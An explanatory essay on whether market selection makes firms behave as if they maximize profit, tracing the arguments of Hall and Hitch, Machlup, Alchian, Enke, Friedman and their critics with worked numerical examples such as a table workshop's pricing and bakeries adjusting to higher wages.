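# Does market selection make firms act as if they maximize profit?

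## What does it mean to say that firms act as if they maximize profit?

The standard assumption in economics is that firms maximize profit, meaning that each firm chooses the most profitable action open to it. Economists use this assumption to work out how prices, output and employment respond when a tax, a wage or the demand for a product changes. Critics have always objected that managers often lack the information to make such a choice and that many care about things besides profit.

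Economists can accept most of this and still defend the assumption by appealing to competition. Profitable firms grow or are copied, while unprofitable firms shrink or close, a process called market selection. According to the market selection hypothesis, if selection is strict enough, the remaining firms will behave like maximizers whatever their managers intend, and economists can model the market *as if* every firm maximized profit. Armen Alchian gave a cautious version of the argument in 1950 and Milton Friedman a bolder one in 1953, and economists have disagreed about it ever since.

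### The most profitable price and the customary price

Suppose a workshop makes tables. At £100 it sells one table a week, and to sell each additional table per week, it has to lower the price of all of them by £10. Wood and labor, including the owner's labor, cost £30 a table. Rent is £90 a week however many tables the workshop makes.

| Tables per week | Price | Revenue | Revenue added by the last table | Cost added by the last table | Total cost | Profit |
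|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100 | £100 | £100 | £30 | £120 | −£20 |
| 2 | £90 | £180 | £80 | £30 | £150 | £30 |
| 3 | £80 | £240 | £60 | £30 | £180 | £60 |
| 4 | £70 | £280 | £40 | £30 | £210 | £70 |
| 5 | £60 | £300 | £20 | £30 | £240 | £60 |
| 6 | £50 | £300 | £0 | £30 | £270 | £30 |

Marginal revenue is the revenue that one more unit brings in, and marginal cost is the cost of making it. The fourth table adds £40 to revenue and £30 to cost, so it is worth making. The fifth adds only £20 to revenue and also costs £30, so a maximizing owner stops at four and charges £70. If output could vary by tiny amounts, revenue from q tables would be 110q − 10q² and marginal revenue would be 110 − 20q, which equals the marginal cost of £30 at exactly four tables. The textbook rule is therefore that a firm should expand output until marginal revenue equals marginal cost. For a firm too small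 to affect the market price, each extra unit brings in the full price, so the rule becomes price equals marginal cost.

The rent does not appear in this rule. It affects whether the workshop should stay open, but not the best price.

Many firms instead set prices by working out the full cost of a unit, including a share of the rent, and adding a customary percentage. Suppose the owner expects to sell five tables. The rent then comes to £18 a table, full cost is £48, and a markup of 25 percent gives a price of £60. The workshop does sell five tables at that price and makes a profit of £60, which is £10 less than it could. Now suppose a different owner expects to sell four tables and uses a markup of one third. Full cost is £52.50, the price is £70, and the profit is £70, the highest possible. This owner has never heard of marginal revenue but still acts as if maximizing profit, because as-if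 maximization requires only that a firm's behavior match a maximizer's, whatever process produces it.

But the match can fail when conditions change. If the landlord raises the rent to £120, a maximizer keeps the price at £70, since neither marginal revenue nor marginal cost has changed, and earns £40. The owner who uses the one-third markup still expects to sell four tables, so they calculate a full cost of £60 per table and charge £80. They sell three tables and earn £30. So the claim that a firm acts as if it maximizes profit is incomplete until someone specifies the conditions under which it holds, and whether they include conditions the firm has not met before.

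### What businessmen told economists

In the 1930s a group of Oxford economists asked businessmen how they set prices, and R. L. Hall and C. J. Hitch published the results in 1939. The blog post *Hall and Hitch on Marginal Cost and Price* (2013) reprints the passages in which they describe trying to find businessmen using the textbook rule. They asked about the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of sales a firm loses when it raises its price by one percent (for the workshop at £70 it is 1.75). Most answers were vague. Many businessmen, perhaps most, made no attempt to estimate either elasticity or marginal cost, even implicitly.

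The firms instead charged full cost plus a margin for profit, often 10 percent. Of 38 firms, 12 always priced this way, 15 did so in normal times, and 3 did so in principle but had stopped in practice because of a long slump in textiles. These counts appear in a Japanese translation of the article by 宮坂 (Miyasaka), in *フル・コスト・プリンシプル研究（2）*. Hall and Hitch concluded that if the rule ever produced maximum profit, it did so as an accidental, or possibly evolutionary, by-product. They made this passing remark about evolution eleven years before Alchian's article.

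Hall and Hitch admitted that their sample was weak. They had reached the firms through personal introductions, 33 of the 38 were manufacturers, and they suspected that the people who agreed to talk were more capable than average. Of the 18 firms that followed the full-cost rule normally or in principle, 12 said they would price below full cost if trade became bad enough.

Hall and Hitch also gave a reason why keeping a customary price might be profitable. A seller with a few rivals expects them to match a price cut but fears they will not match an increase. Raising its price would therefore lose it many customers and cutting it would gain few, so the existing price remains the most profitable over a wide range of costs. This explains why a price stays the same once it is set, but not why it settled at full cost plus 10 percent.

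John Maynard Keynes, writing in the same year, had heard much the same from businessmen. In the passage that the blog post reprints, they insisted that pricing by marginal calculations "would rapidly land in bankruptcy anyone who practised it". This is also a selection argument, but it implies that the market would eliminate firms that price by marginal calculations. The fear is reasonable if it concerns a price equal to marginal cost, because at £30 a table the workshop would recover none of its rent. But under the textbook rule the workshop would charge £70, and only firms with no influence over the price would sell at a price equal to marginal cost.

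Later and much larger surveys found the same habit, so it was not peculiar to the 1930s. Altomonte (2015) reported on more than 14,000 European firms. Among those that set their own prices, roughly 75 percent said that they added a markup to total cost, and 25 percent added one to variable or marginal cost. These answers don't show how firms choose the size of the markup. A firm that trims its margin whenever customers become more sensitive to price may come close to maximizing profit, like the owner who adds a third.

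The open dispute began in 1946 over wages. The textbook rule is that a firm hires workers until the last one adds only as much to revenue as he or she costs, so a higher wage should mean fewer jobs. In *Shortcomings of Marginal Analysis for Wage-Employment Problems* (1946), Richard Lester attacked this reasoning from the point of view of the individual firm. Fritz Machlup replied in the same journal, the *American Economic Review*, and the exchange ran to six articles and notes within a year. The participants argued over whether mailed questionnaires could reveal how managers decide, and over findings that employment hardly responded to wages.

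Machlup's best-remembered point was an analogy with a driver overtaking a truck. A complete theory of overtaking would include the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them and the car's acceleration, but drivers size up the situation and go without solving any equations. Machlup argued that, similarly, showing that managers cannot calculate marginal cost does not refute the theory of the firm.

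Twenty years later, Machlup (1967), in *Theories of the Firm*, pointed out a limit that readers of the analogy had missed. The theory predicts that traffic will slow in fog, but not that any particular driver will slow down, and with only a few cars on the road even the prediction about traffic may fail. Likewise, the theory of the firm can predict how a wage increase will affect the price of cotton textiles, but not what a particular corporation will charge. Machlup accepted that industries with few sellers need a richer theory.

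This defense is narrower than it may seem. Drivers overtake competently because they have practiced and want to avoid a crash. Machlup's analogy includes nothing comparable that would lead a firm with an inherited markup to price competently.

### Survivors, market outcomes and motives

People in this debate were often defending or attacking different claims. The claim about survivors is that firms that do not maximize profit are driven out of business. The claim about market outcomes is that prices and quantities end up the same as they would if every firm maximized profit. The claim about motives is that surviving firms are actually trying to maximize profit.

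In 1967 Machlup apologized for a sentence in his 1946 article that had made the theory sound like an account of what real businessmen perceive, when he had meant it to explain changes in prices. Alchian remembered Machlup's exchange with Lester as a dispute about motives, in which Lester denied that businessmen think in terms of marginal cost, Machlup insisted that they do, and both thought this settled whether the theory was right. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) reports that Alchian called both positions irrelevant.

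The table workshop shows how the claim about survivors can be true while the claim about motives is false. Suppose four towns each have one workshop with the costs and customers given above, at the original rent of £90. Each owner charges a price inherited from a parent: £50, £60, £70 or £80. Their weekly profits are £30, £60, £70 and £60. Other tradespeople want the premises, and their bids push every rent up by £70 a week. The owner who charges £70 now breaks even, with her own labor paid for. Those who charge £50, £60 and £80 lose £40, £10 and £10 a week, and close when their savings run out.

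Every workshop that failed to maximize profit has closed. The surviving owner charges £70 because her mother did, and would think it greedy to look for a better price. If Hall and Hitch had interviewed her, they would have correctly recorded her as another business owner with no idea of marginal revenue. Such interviews are good evidence against the claim about motives. They provide very little evidence on the claim about survivors, because a survey of firms in business today leaves out the ones that have closed.

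The claim about market outcomes needs its own evidence. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, separate it from the question of whether the market selects maximizers, and they list ways it could be true without selection. Many firms' mistakes might cancel out when their supplies are added together, or firms might learn from experience.

### Variation, retention and selection

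An argument from selection requires three conditions. Firms must differ in what they do (variation), they must keep doing it for some time or pass it on to others (retention), and what they do must affect whether they grow or shrink (selection). In Alchian's analogy with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Blume and Easley describe two ways profit can affect a firm's growth. Firms that pay for their own expansion grow out of past earnings, and losses eventually exhaust their funds. When firms need outside money, investors may refuse it after poor results.

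The replicator equation, which comes from mathematical biology, puts the process in its simplest form. Sort the firms into types according to how they behave. Let xᵢ be the share of the market that type i holds, fᵢ the rate at which firms of that type grow, and f̄ the average growth rate, with each type counted in proportion to its share. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

A type's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. The share is the type's size divided by the market's size, so it rises when the type grows faster than the market and falls when the type grows more slowly.

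Suppose two types of firm each hold half of a market, and one grows at 10 percent a year and the other at 4 percent. The average is 7 percent, so the faster type gains 0.5 × 3, or 1.5 percentage points of market share, in the first year. If the gap in growth rates stays the same, the faster type takes about 37 years to reach nine-tenths of the market and about 77 years to reach 99 percent. A small advantage in growth is enough to take over a market eventually, but it can take decades.

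The equation compares each type with the average of the types present, not with the highest possible profit. A type whose share is zero stays at zero. If none of the four workshops had charged £70, selection among them could not have produced that price, which is why Blume and Easley stress that selection works only on behavior that already exists in the economy. Growth rates can also change, because prices move as some types expand. Higher profit does not guarantee faster growth, since a type that earns more but pays everything out to its owners can lose share to one that earns less and reinvests.

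### The parts of a firm

So far each firm has been one owner with one price. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, complains that textbook economics treats even giant corporations as single rational actors and no longer considers how profit maximization would come about inside them. A corporation has departments for sales, production and finance, whose heads want different things. Machlup listed many things they may want instead of profit, including leisure, a higher salary, prestige, the goodwill of their subordinates and a fine piece of engineering. Information also changes as it moves up through management, so the people at the top may base their decisions on a distorted account.

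Machlup doubted that any of this mattered much under competition. Suppose a new tariff shuts out foreign goods and demand for a firm's product rises. One vice president wants to raise the price and leave output alone, while another wants to produce more at the old price. Machlup argued that whatever compromise they reach will probably go in the same direction as the profit-maximizing response. His argument covers only the direction of the response, and only in an industry with free entry and more than a few firms. He gave no evidence on how such compromises turn out.

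If he was right, a firm can respond to its market much as a profit maximizer would, even though nobody inside it is trying to maximize its profit. Market selection depends on the financial results of the whole firm. It affects the sales manager's desire to sell more or the engineer's pride only indirectly, through what the firm does about them. The same problem arises for anything whose parts have their own aims but which survives or fails by its overall result.

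## What did Alchian argue in 1950?

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in June 1950, Alchian agreed with the critics that firms do not maximize profit. He went further than most of them by arguing that under uncertainty firms cannot even try to. He still thought economists could use their existing tools to predict how an industry responds to a tax or a wage increase. To show this, he first asked what economists could predict if firms had no foresight or purpose, and then added purpose back.

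### Why "maximize profit" does not tell a firm what to do

Alchian called a choice uncertain when each action has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. Suppose the owner of the table workshop can spend the summer making either tables or garden benches. Tables are equally likely to earn a profit of £60 or £80 a week. Benches will earn £180 a week if the summer is dry and lose £20 a week if it is wet, and the two are equally likely.

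If a firm must choose between making benches, which do better in a dry summer, and tables, which do better in a wet one, nobody can say which will earn more until the summer is over. Alchian therefore accepted "maximum profits" as a description of a result, the largest profits that the available actions could have produced. He rejected "profit maximization" as a rule for choosing an action, because it identifies the best action only when the ranges of possible profits do not overlap. He credited the point to another economist, Gerhard Tintner.

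Alchian argued that the difficulty lies in the spread of possible outcomes, which the average leaves out. Benches average £80 and tables £70, but an owner whose savings would not last through a wet summer has good reason to make tables. Alchian showed that sensible owners with the same information may choose differently, and that the best choice beforehand will often not turn out to be the most profitable one. He did not show that firms have nothing to aim at, because "choose the highest average" is still a definite rule, and Friedman stated his own version in terms of expected returns three years later.

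### Positive profit is enough

Alchian proposed studying which firms survive instead of how they reason. To survive, a firm needs to make some profit, which is a much weaker requirement than making the maximum profit. "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," he wrote, because a firm, like a runner in a race where everybody loafs, only has to do better than its actual competitors.

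Suppose the only workshops were the ones charging £50, £60 and £80, and rents rose by £60 a week. The workshops charging £60 and £80 would break even and stay open, although either could have made £10 a week by charging £70. Some economists would answer that breaking even and maximizing profit are the same requirement, because under perfect competition a firm must maximize to break even. Alchian replied that this argument relies on a very implausible assumption, which obscures an important difference between the two.

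Uncertainty loosens the requirement further. Suppose eight owners, in towns with unrelated weather, make benches for three summers. On average, one of them will get three dry summers and earn £180 a week, which no table maker can match, even though that owner took the same gamble as the other seven. Alchian expected that the more uncertain the world is, the more often profits will go to the venturesome and lucky instead of the careful.

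### Predicting an industry in which nobody adjusts

In Alchian's best-known example, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which road has gas can predict where the traffic will soon be, even though the travelers had no reason for their choices. If the gas supplies move to another road, the travelers stranded there can set off again, and the traffic shifts without anyone changing route. People who saw only the moving cars might think the drivers had planned well. Alchian described such survivors as "adopted" by the environment rather than as having adapted to it.

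The second half of this example favors the argument more than most markets would. A stranded traveler still has the car and can resume the trip when conditions change, but a bankrupt firm usually cannot start up again, so new firms of the right type have to appear.

Alchian then applied the idea to whether higher wages reduce employment, the question Lester and Machlup had disagreed about. He gave no figures, but a simple example shows how the argument works. Suppose that 20 bakeries all bake the same amount of bread and that an oven costs £10 a day. Ten bakeries use many workers and few ovens, and the other ten use few workers and many ovens.

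| Type of bakery | Workers | Ovens | Daily cost at a wage of £10 | Daily cost at a wage of £12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many workers | 10 | 5 | £150 | £170 |
| Many ovens | 6 | 9 | £150 | £162 |

Bakeries with many workers are at a disadvantage at the higher wage. Suppose five of them close and five new bakeries with many ovens take their place. The industry goes from 160 workers and 140 ovens to 140 workers and 160 ovens, so the average falls from 1.14 to 0.88 workers per oven. If Lester had sent the surviving owners a questionnaire, they could all have truthfully answered that the wage increase had not changed how many workers they employed.

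Alchian concluded that the questionnaires economists had used until then could not test the textbook theory of wages and employment. The theory predicts how the average of a changing set of firms behaves, and no single firm has to behave that way.

However, employment falls only as fast as some bakeries close and others open, so the example does not support a prediction that it will fall within months. The example also assumes that the two types of bakery are equally good at everything else. If the bakeries with many ovens also wasted £10 of flour a day, their daily cost at the higher wage would be £172. They would still lose ground to the others, though more slowly, and the average number of workers per oven could keep rising. Alchian allowed for this when he wrote that firms using less labor would have lower costs and better chances of survival "to that extent".

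### What a long life says about a firm

Alchian argued that luck alone could keep some companies in business for a long time, even though lasting a century looks like evidence of good management. He borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins against each other, once a second for eight hours a day. One player in each pair takes the lead on the first toss, and the pair stops as soon as the score is level again.

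For large *n*, the chance that a pair is still playing after *n* tosses is about √(2/(π*n*)). If the pairs play every day of the year, the formula gives these numbers.

| Time played | Tosses | Pairs still playing, out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 28,800 | 4,700 |
| 1 year | 10.5 million | 246 |
| 10 years | 105 million | 78 |
| 100 years | 1.05 billion | 25 |
| 1,000 years | 10.5 billion | 8 |

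Alchian wrote that "about a hundred-odd" pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if heirs took over the game, "a dozen or so" after a thousand. These figures are somewhat too high, since even a working year of 250 days gives only 94 and 9, but his point does not depend on the difference.

The number of pairs still playing falls with the square root of time, so playing a hundred times as long removes only nine-tenths of them. A new pair has a 78 in a million chance of lasting ten years, but a pair that has already lasted ten years has a 71 percent chance of lasting another ten, because one player is by then far ahead and a large lead usually takes a long time to lose. After the first toss, the leads of all the pairs add up to a million. The game is fair, so the total stays at about a million on average, counting each finished pair as zero. After ten years only 78 pairs are left,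 so their leaders are ahead by an average of nearly 13,000 tosses.

Someone who studied only the surviving pairs would find that the oldest were the safest and that their leaders had built up large reserves, which is also how old, well-run companies would look. Alchian argued that nobody can infer anything from a firm's age without knowing how many firms started out, and how large, risky and frequent their bets were. He even suggested that there might be too few old firms, rather than too many, for luck to explain.

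Borel's coin-tossing game shows that long survival is not enough to prove skill. It does not show that old firms were merely lucky, because coin tossers, unlike firms, cannot improve with practice, and the player who is behind stays in the game as long as the leader does.

### Copying, accidents and trial and error

Alchian did not believe that businesspeople act at random. After showing what selection could do even if no one acted with a purpose, he described two ways people try to make a profit when they cannot work out the best action.

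Alchian argued that firms may copy others that are doing well. He thought this explained many of the customs that surveys had found, including conventional markups, standard accounting ratios and following another firm's price. Such rules come from what seemed to work for somebody. A mistake made while following custom is also easier to excuse than a failed experiment. Yet if a firm succeeded by luck, its imitators may copy habits that had nothing to do with its success.

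In a footnote Alchian added that a firm can't be sure of following a full-cost pricing rule. The workshop owner who adds 25 percent and charges £60 is counting on selling five tables. If only three customers come, the rent is £30 a table and the full cost is £60, so the £60 price includes no markup. Alchian compared this to controlling the speed of a car by moving the needle on the speedometer.

Copying also produces new methods by accident. A firm that copies a rival badly may end up with a feature the rival lacks, and if the feature helps, others copy it. Alchian noted that when people break with custom, others call them innovators if they succeed and reckless if they fail.

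The other way is trial and error, which economists had often assumed would lead a firm to the most profitable action. Alchian compared the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can crawl to the top of the rock it is on, but to reach the top of the mound it might have to climb down first or hop to another rock.

The workshop can get stuck in the same way. At its original rent, it earns £70 a week at £70 a table. Suppose the owner could hire a machine for £85 a week that saves £20 on every table. The table compares the weekly profits.

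| | Price £70, four tables sold | Price £60, five tables sold |
|---|---|---|
| Without the machine | £70 | £60 |
| With the machine | £65 | £75 |

Hiring the machine without changing the price lowers profit, and so does cutting the price without hiring the machine. Doing both raises it to £75. An owner who tries one change at a time and keeps only the improvements will never find this out. Later economists built formal models in which whole markets get stuck at an inferior option.

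To reach the best action by trial and error, the owner must also be able to tell whether a change helped. If demand, wages and rivals' prices all move during the trial, higher profit may have nothing to do with the change. In that case, Alchian argued, the owner learns only whether the firm's results are tolerable. He thought the available evidence was overwhelmingly against either condition being met, though he cited none of it.

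### Selection works only on what firms try

Alchian argued that how common a business practice becomes depends on how likely firms are to adopt it and how likely it is to survive once adopted. He saw no reason to think that firms are most likely to try the most viable practices.

Alchian pointed out that if enough people act at random, some of them will make the best possible choice. With enough random bettors at a racetrack, somebody will pick the winners of all eight races. But if six horses run in each race, there are about 1.7 million ways to bet, so it would take roughly that many bettors to expect one of them to pick every winner. The 50 firms in an industry try far fewer combinations of price, product, location and equipment than are available to them.

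Alchian therefore warned that an economist who argues that firms' actions will converge on what perfect foresight would have recommended "may be pushing his luck too far". He added that the usual predictions about taxes and minimum wages are reliable only to the extent that the starting point is close to the optimum. He did say that selection may push the surviving firms *toward* the optimum. This claim about the direction in which an industry changes is weaker than both the claim about survivors and the claim about market outcomes.

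Later accounts often leave out the warning. Alchian himself did so in a 1996 essay, reprinted in *Choice and Cost under Uncertainty* (Alchian 2006). There he recalled arguing that competitive trial and error will evolve toward the fittest, "whom economists characterize as profit maximizers". In 1950 he had expressly denied that one could rely on trial and error to do this.

Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, argued that a firm's survival is some evidence that it is more efficient than the firms that failed, and so gives regulators an initial reason to leave its practices alone. They added that even layers of bureaucracy that look wasteful may protect the firm from its employees' biases. That may be true of a particular practice, but Borel's example shows that survival is weak evidence until somebody counts the firms that began with the same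 practice and failed.

### Was the argument about biology?

The economist Edith Penrose, a former student of Machlup's, attacked Alchian's argument in 1952. Liberty Matters' *The Centrality of Human Purposiveness* (2017) quotes her objection that biological analogies suggest explanations that "do not depend upon the conscious willed decisions of human beings". Before a market can select a profitable strategy, someone has to notice the opportunity and decide to pursue it. Penrose thought a theory of the firm should explain this step.

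She also objected to the analogy on political grounds. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, quotes her complaint that it gives the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness'" and draws attention away from ethics and public policy.

Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on biology. He said that an early draft had not mentioned it, and that he had added the analogy because readers thought it would help. Penrose answered by quoting Alchian's 1950 statement that the approach "embodies the principles of biological evolution and natural selection".

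Alchian's reply is convincing on the biological analogy, since the examples of the bakeries and the travelers don't depend on biology. It is a weaker answer to Penrose's complaint about human decisions. In 1950 he acknowledged purposeful behavior, including imitation and deliberate innovation, but he said little about why firms try some things and not others. By his own account, selection can work only on what they try. Hodgson has since argued in *Darwinism in economics* that Darwinian explanations do not exclude human intentions. Late in life, Penrose told Hodgson that she had changed her mind.

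Penrose raised another objection, which Gojon (2023) describes. If economists could tell which firms would survive, they would also know how to make a profit. This is a real problem for the story of the travelers, because an economist who knew which road had gas could make money from that knowledge. The objection is weaker against the argument about wages, because an economist can know that higher wages hurt firms that use a lot of labor more than other firms without knowing which bakery will do well.

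Some evidence supports Alchian's account of where his argument came from. Levallois traces it mainly to statistics and to Alchian's work at the RAND Corporation, a research organization funded by the US Air Force. In 1938 Alchian had taken a course on the methods of Ronald Fisher, a statistician and theorist of natural selection. Fisher treated evolution as a change in the makeup of a population, and the argument about wages treats an industry the same way.

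At RAND, Alchian studied the cost of building military airplanes. He finished the study by 1949 but could not publish it until 1963 because it used classified data. He found that the standard formula for predicting how much labor a run of 1,000 airplanes would need was wrong by an average of 25 percent. He concluded that nobody could reliably choose between two plans that differed by less than the error in the estimates. This idea is very close to that of overlapping ranges in his 1950 article.

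Levallois also connects the article to a dispute at RAND over a study that ranked bombing systems. Critics said the study put too little weight on the lives of aircrews. The dates fit this connection less well, because RAND presented the study to the Air Force in January 1950, and Alchian had already written to Friedman about a revised draft of his article in November 1949.

In 1996 Alchian recalled the origin differently. He said the idea had come to him in class, while he was complaining about Lester and Machlup, and that they should have said "Read Darwin!" His father had given him Darwin to read in high school. The letter to Friedman is better evidence than a memory from nearly half a century later. In it, Alchian described the article as an attempt to bring into economics the methods of both evolutionary biology and statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains the steady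 pressure of a gas by the random movements of its molecules.

The comparison with a gas helps explain how an industry can be predictable when its firms are not. But it leaves out retention. The average number of workers per oven stays down only if firms keep their methods. Levallois notes that Alchian never made clear why firms keep them, and that both Penrose and Winter regarded this as a serious weakness.

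## What did Friedman add, and does good prediction support him?

Alchian thought his classroom remarks on Lester and Machlup were too obvious to publish. Levallois reports that he wrote them up because his colleague Stephen Enke urged him to. A year later, Enke extended the argument in *On Maximizing Profits* (1951), which considers industries of actively competing firms rather than collections of isolated monopolies. He argued that in the long run, only firms that have come close to their best position, through luck or skill, will earn enough to survive, so that economists can predict what the industry will do "as if each and every firm knew how to secure maximum long-run profits". *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) groups Enke's sentence with the arguments of Alchian and Friedman.

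Alchian required only that a firm make some profit. Enke's step depends on competition raising that requirement until only the best action meets it, as it did for the four workshops when rents rose by £70 a week. For this to happen, some firm must already have found the best price, and rivals must bid for premises until firms charging any other price make no profit.

### Falling bodies, leaves and billiards

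Friedman's essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) is about how to judge economic theories, and the profit-maximizing firm is one of its main examples. Friedman argued that a theory's assumptions need not describe the world accurately. In his view, economists should ask whether its predictions are accurate enough for their purpose and whether another theory predicts better.

Friedman thought the dispute between Lester and Machlup had mostly missed the question of whether the theory predicts well, because both sides argued about how businessmen make decisions. Lester had also offered evidence on the theory's predictions, including how employment responded to American minimum wages, but Friedman found that only one reply, a short one by George Stigler, dealt with it. He compared asking businessmen how they make decisions with asking people in their eighties why they had lived so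 long, though he allowed that such surveys could suggest new hypotheses.

Friedman's first example came from physics. In a vacuum, a body falls s = ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32, so a ball dropped from a roof 64 feet up should land after two seconds. The formula works well for the ball even though the air around it presses on it at about 15 pounds per square inch. It fails badly for a feather at the same pressure, and for a ball dropped from an airplane at 30,000 feet, where the pressure is lower. Friedman concluded that one has to test the formula in different circumstances to learn whether 15 pounds is close enough to zero, and he regarded a list of the circumstances where it works as part of the hypothesis.

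Friedman suggested that the leaves on a tree are arranged as if each leaf sought as much sunlight as possible, given where its neighbors are, and knew the physics needed to find it. Even though leaves cannot seek anything, this hypothesis correctly predicts that they are usually denser on the south side of a tree, and less so where something shades that side.

Another of Friedman's examples, which he had used before with the statistician Leonard Savage, is an expert billiard player who makes shots as if he could measure the angles by eye and solve the equations for the path of the balls. If asked how he does it, the player may say that he just figures it out. Friedman thought much the same reasoning applied to firms. He wrote that, under a wide range of circumstances, they behave as if they sought the highest expected returns, knew their cost and demand curves, and pushed every line of action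 to the point where marginal cost equals marginal revenue.

### Two defenses of one assumption

Friedman gave two separate reasons for believing that firms act as if they maximize profit, one of which is selection. Habit, chance or something else may determine what a firm does. If its behavior happens to match informed profit maximization, the firm will prosper and have the resources to expand. If not, it will tend to lose resources and will need outside money to stay open. Friedman wrote that, given this process, economists can accept the hypothesis largely because it "summarizes appropriately the conditions for survival".

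Friedman's other reason, which he called even more important, was that economists had applied the hypothesis to countless problems and repeatedly found nothing to contradict its implications. He listed no such applications, and said the evidence was scattered and very hard to document. He also counted economists' long use of the hypothesis, and their failure to widely accept any alternative, as strong indirect evidence for it. This is itself an argument from survival, and as with Borel's coin tossers, it is hard to know what survival proves without knowing how many rivals the theory faced and how severe the tests were.

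Friedman's two defenses, good prediction and market selection, support each other only in part. A record of good predictions shows that a theory has worked in the conditions economists have tried, but it gives little guidance about new ones. If selection is what makes the theory work, economists can expect it to do well where competition has had time to drive out less profitable firms, and worse elsewhere. But selection is then a claim about how markets operate, and it can be false. An economist who relies on it can't dismiss evidence about how firms grow and close by saying that a theory's assumptions needn't be realistic.

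Friedman argued that economists could treat cigarette makers as if they were perfectly competitive when predicting the effect of a cigarette tax, but that the same assumption would have misled them about price controls in the Second World War. Costs rose while the legal price stayed the same. Perfectly competitive firms would have produced less, because their price already equaled their marginal cost. The cigarette makers largely kept to the legal price and produced substantially more. A profit-maximizing firm with some power over its price could do this, because its price starts out above its marginal cost. The failed prediction is therefore evidence against treating the industry as perfectly competitive, but not against profit maximization.

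Friedman was similarly careful about motives. Suppose an economist assumes that firms seek monopoly power by any means, and correctly predicts that certain industries will adopt basing-point pricing, in which every seller charges for delivery as if the goods had been shipped from the same agreed place. According to Friedman, the correct prediction gives some reason to look for a conspiracy in those industries, but it doesn't show that a court would find evidence of one.

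### How Friedman went beyond Alchian

Alchian had also written about plants. In the passage Levallois quotes, plants grow toward the sunny side of a building because leaves that happen to get more light grow faster. Friedman said he had come up with his example independently, and he explained the leaves by the same process. The two examples support different conclusions, though. Faster growth in the sun is enough to make one side of a tree leafier than the other, but not to put every leaf in the best unoccupied position, because a leaf can grow only where a twig already exists to carry it.

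Friedman also made a stronger claim about firms than Alchian did. Alchian (1950) required only "realized positive profits" for survival, and predicted how the average firm in an industry would change. Friedman described individual firms, and compared them with a firm that has full knowledge of all the actions open to it. He hedged this with phrases such as "under a wide range of circumstances" and "in some way or other approximated", but even approximate maximization is a higher standard than survival.

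Friedman's account of growth leaves out firms that make a profit, but less than they could. At the original rent, the workshop owner who charges £60 a table makes £60 a week in profit when she could make £70. She still loses no resources and could save up for a second workshop. She starts to lose money only once competition raises her rent by more than £60 a week. Friedman's sentence about firms that fail to maximize is therefore true under Enke's condition of strong competition, which Friedman did not repeat.

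Friedman's analogy with an expert billiard player makes the inference from survival to profit maximization look stronger than it is. People call a player an expert only if he wins, so we would expect an expert to play well. A firm only has to cover its costs to stay in business, and whether that requires it to act as if it maximizes profit depends on its competitors.

### Should economists assume selection instead?

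The economist Tjalling Koopmans accepted that selection might be a good reason to believe in profit maximization. But if selection is the basis for that belief, he wrote in *Three Essays on the State of Economic Science* (1957), "we should postulate that basis itself and not the profit maximization which it implies" (quoted in Blume and Easley), because selection implies profit maximization only in certain circumstances.

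Koopmans expected this change to improve the theory's predictions as well as its realism. Economists would look for profit maximization mainly in industries that new firms can easily enter and where survival is hardest, and they would have to explain why some industries have these features. They would also stop adding refinements that assume managers have information and powers of calculation they probably lack.

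Alchian's argument about wages shows why it matters whether firms maximize profit themselves or the market selects the profitable ones. If all bakeries maximize profit, each can be expected to reconsider how many workers it needs when wages rise. If employment changes only through selection, the adjustment may take years. Both theories can predict the same final number of jobs but different numbers in the years before.

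Friedman could reply that maximization is far easier to use. He pointed out that the statement about leaves seeking sunlight replaces a long list of rules about hills, shade and neighboring trees. Yet he found the explanation that leaves grow better in the sun more attractive, because it belongs to a more general theory that has more implications that could turn out to be wrong and has survived tests on many other phenomena. By that standard, a tested theory of how firms grow and close should be preferable to the statement that they behave as if they maximized profit. In 1953 Friedman could fairly say that nobody had developed a widely accepted theory of this kind, but he gave no reason in his essay why economists should not try. Blume and Easley later built a formal model to examine Koopmans's worry.

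### Did Friedman think the theory was true?

Instrumentalists regard a theory as a tool for making predictions and see no point in asking whether it is true. Realists take a theory's success as a sign that it is at least roughly true. The standard reading of Friedman's essay is instrumentalist. Lawrence Boland defended this reading in *A Critique of Friedman's Critics* (1979), arguing that all of Friedman's critics had misunderstood him and that his position was logically sound.

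Others read the same essay as realist. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a volume about the essay and named after it, Uskali Mäki tried to reread and rewrite the essay as a realist statement. On this reading, unrealistic assumptions isolate a real cause from other influences, as the formula for a falling body isolates gravity. In the same volume, the philosopher Jack Vromen devoted a chapter to the selection argument. That argument fits awkwardly with a purely instrumentalist reading, because someone who cares only about predictions doesn't need to explain why they succeed.

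Friedman did nothing to settle the matter. He decided early on not to reply to critics of the essay, and when he reread it around 2002 he found it basically right. Part of the confusion comes from his scare quotes. Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman's "On the methodology of positive economics" ("F53")*, counted 173 of them in 41 pages. The word "assumptions" appears in them about half the time, and Friedman never explained what the quotes meant.

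Hoyningen-Huene thinks it is a mistake to ask whether Friedman was a realist or an instrumentalist, and distinguishes two kinds of false assumption that Friedman treated as one. The formula for a falling body simplifies a real cause and leaves out others, and physicists can correct it step by step, for example by adding air resistance. In the examples of the leaves, the billiard player and the firm, Friedman instead replaced the real process with rational calculation, which is supposed to have the same effect. Small corrections can't turn that calculation back into the real process. Physicists also make such replacements, for example when they treat the nucleus of an atom as a drop of liquid, and can still believe that physics describes reality.

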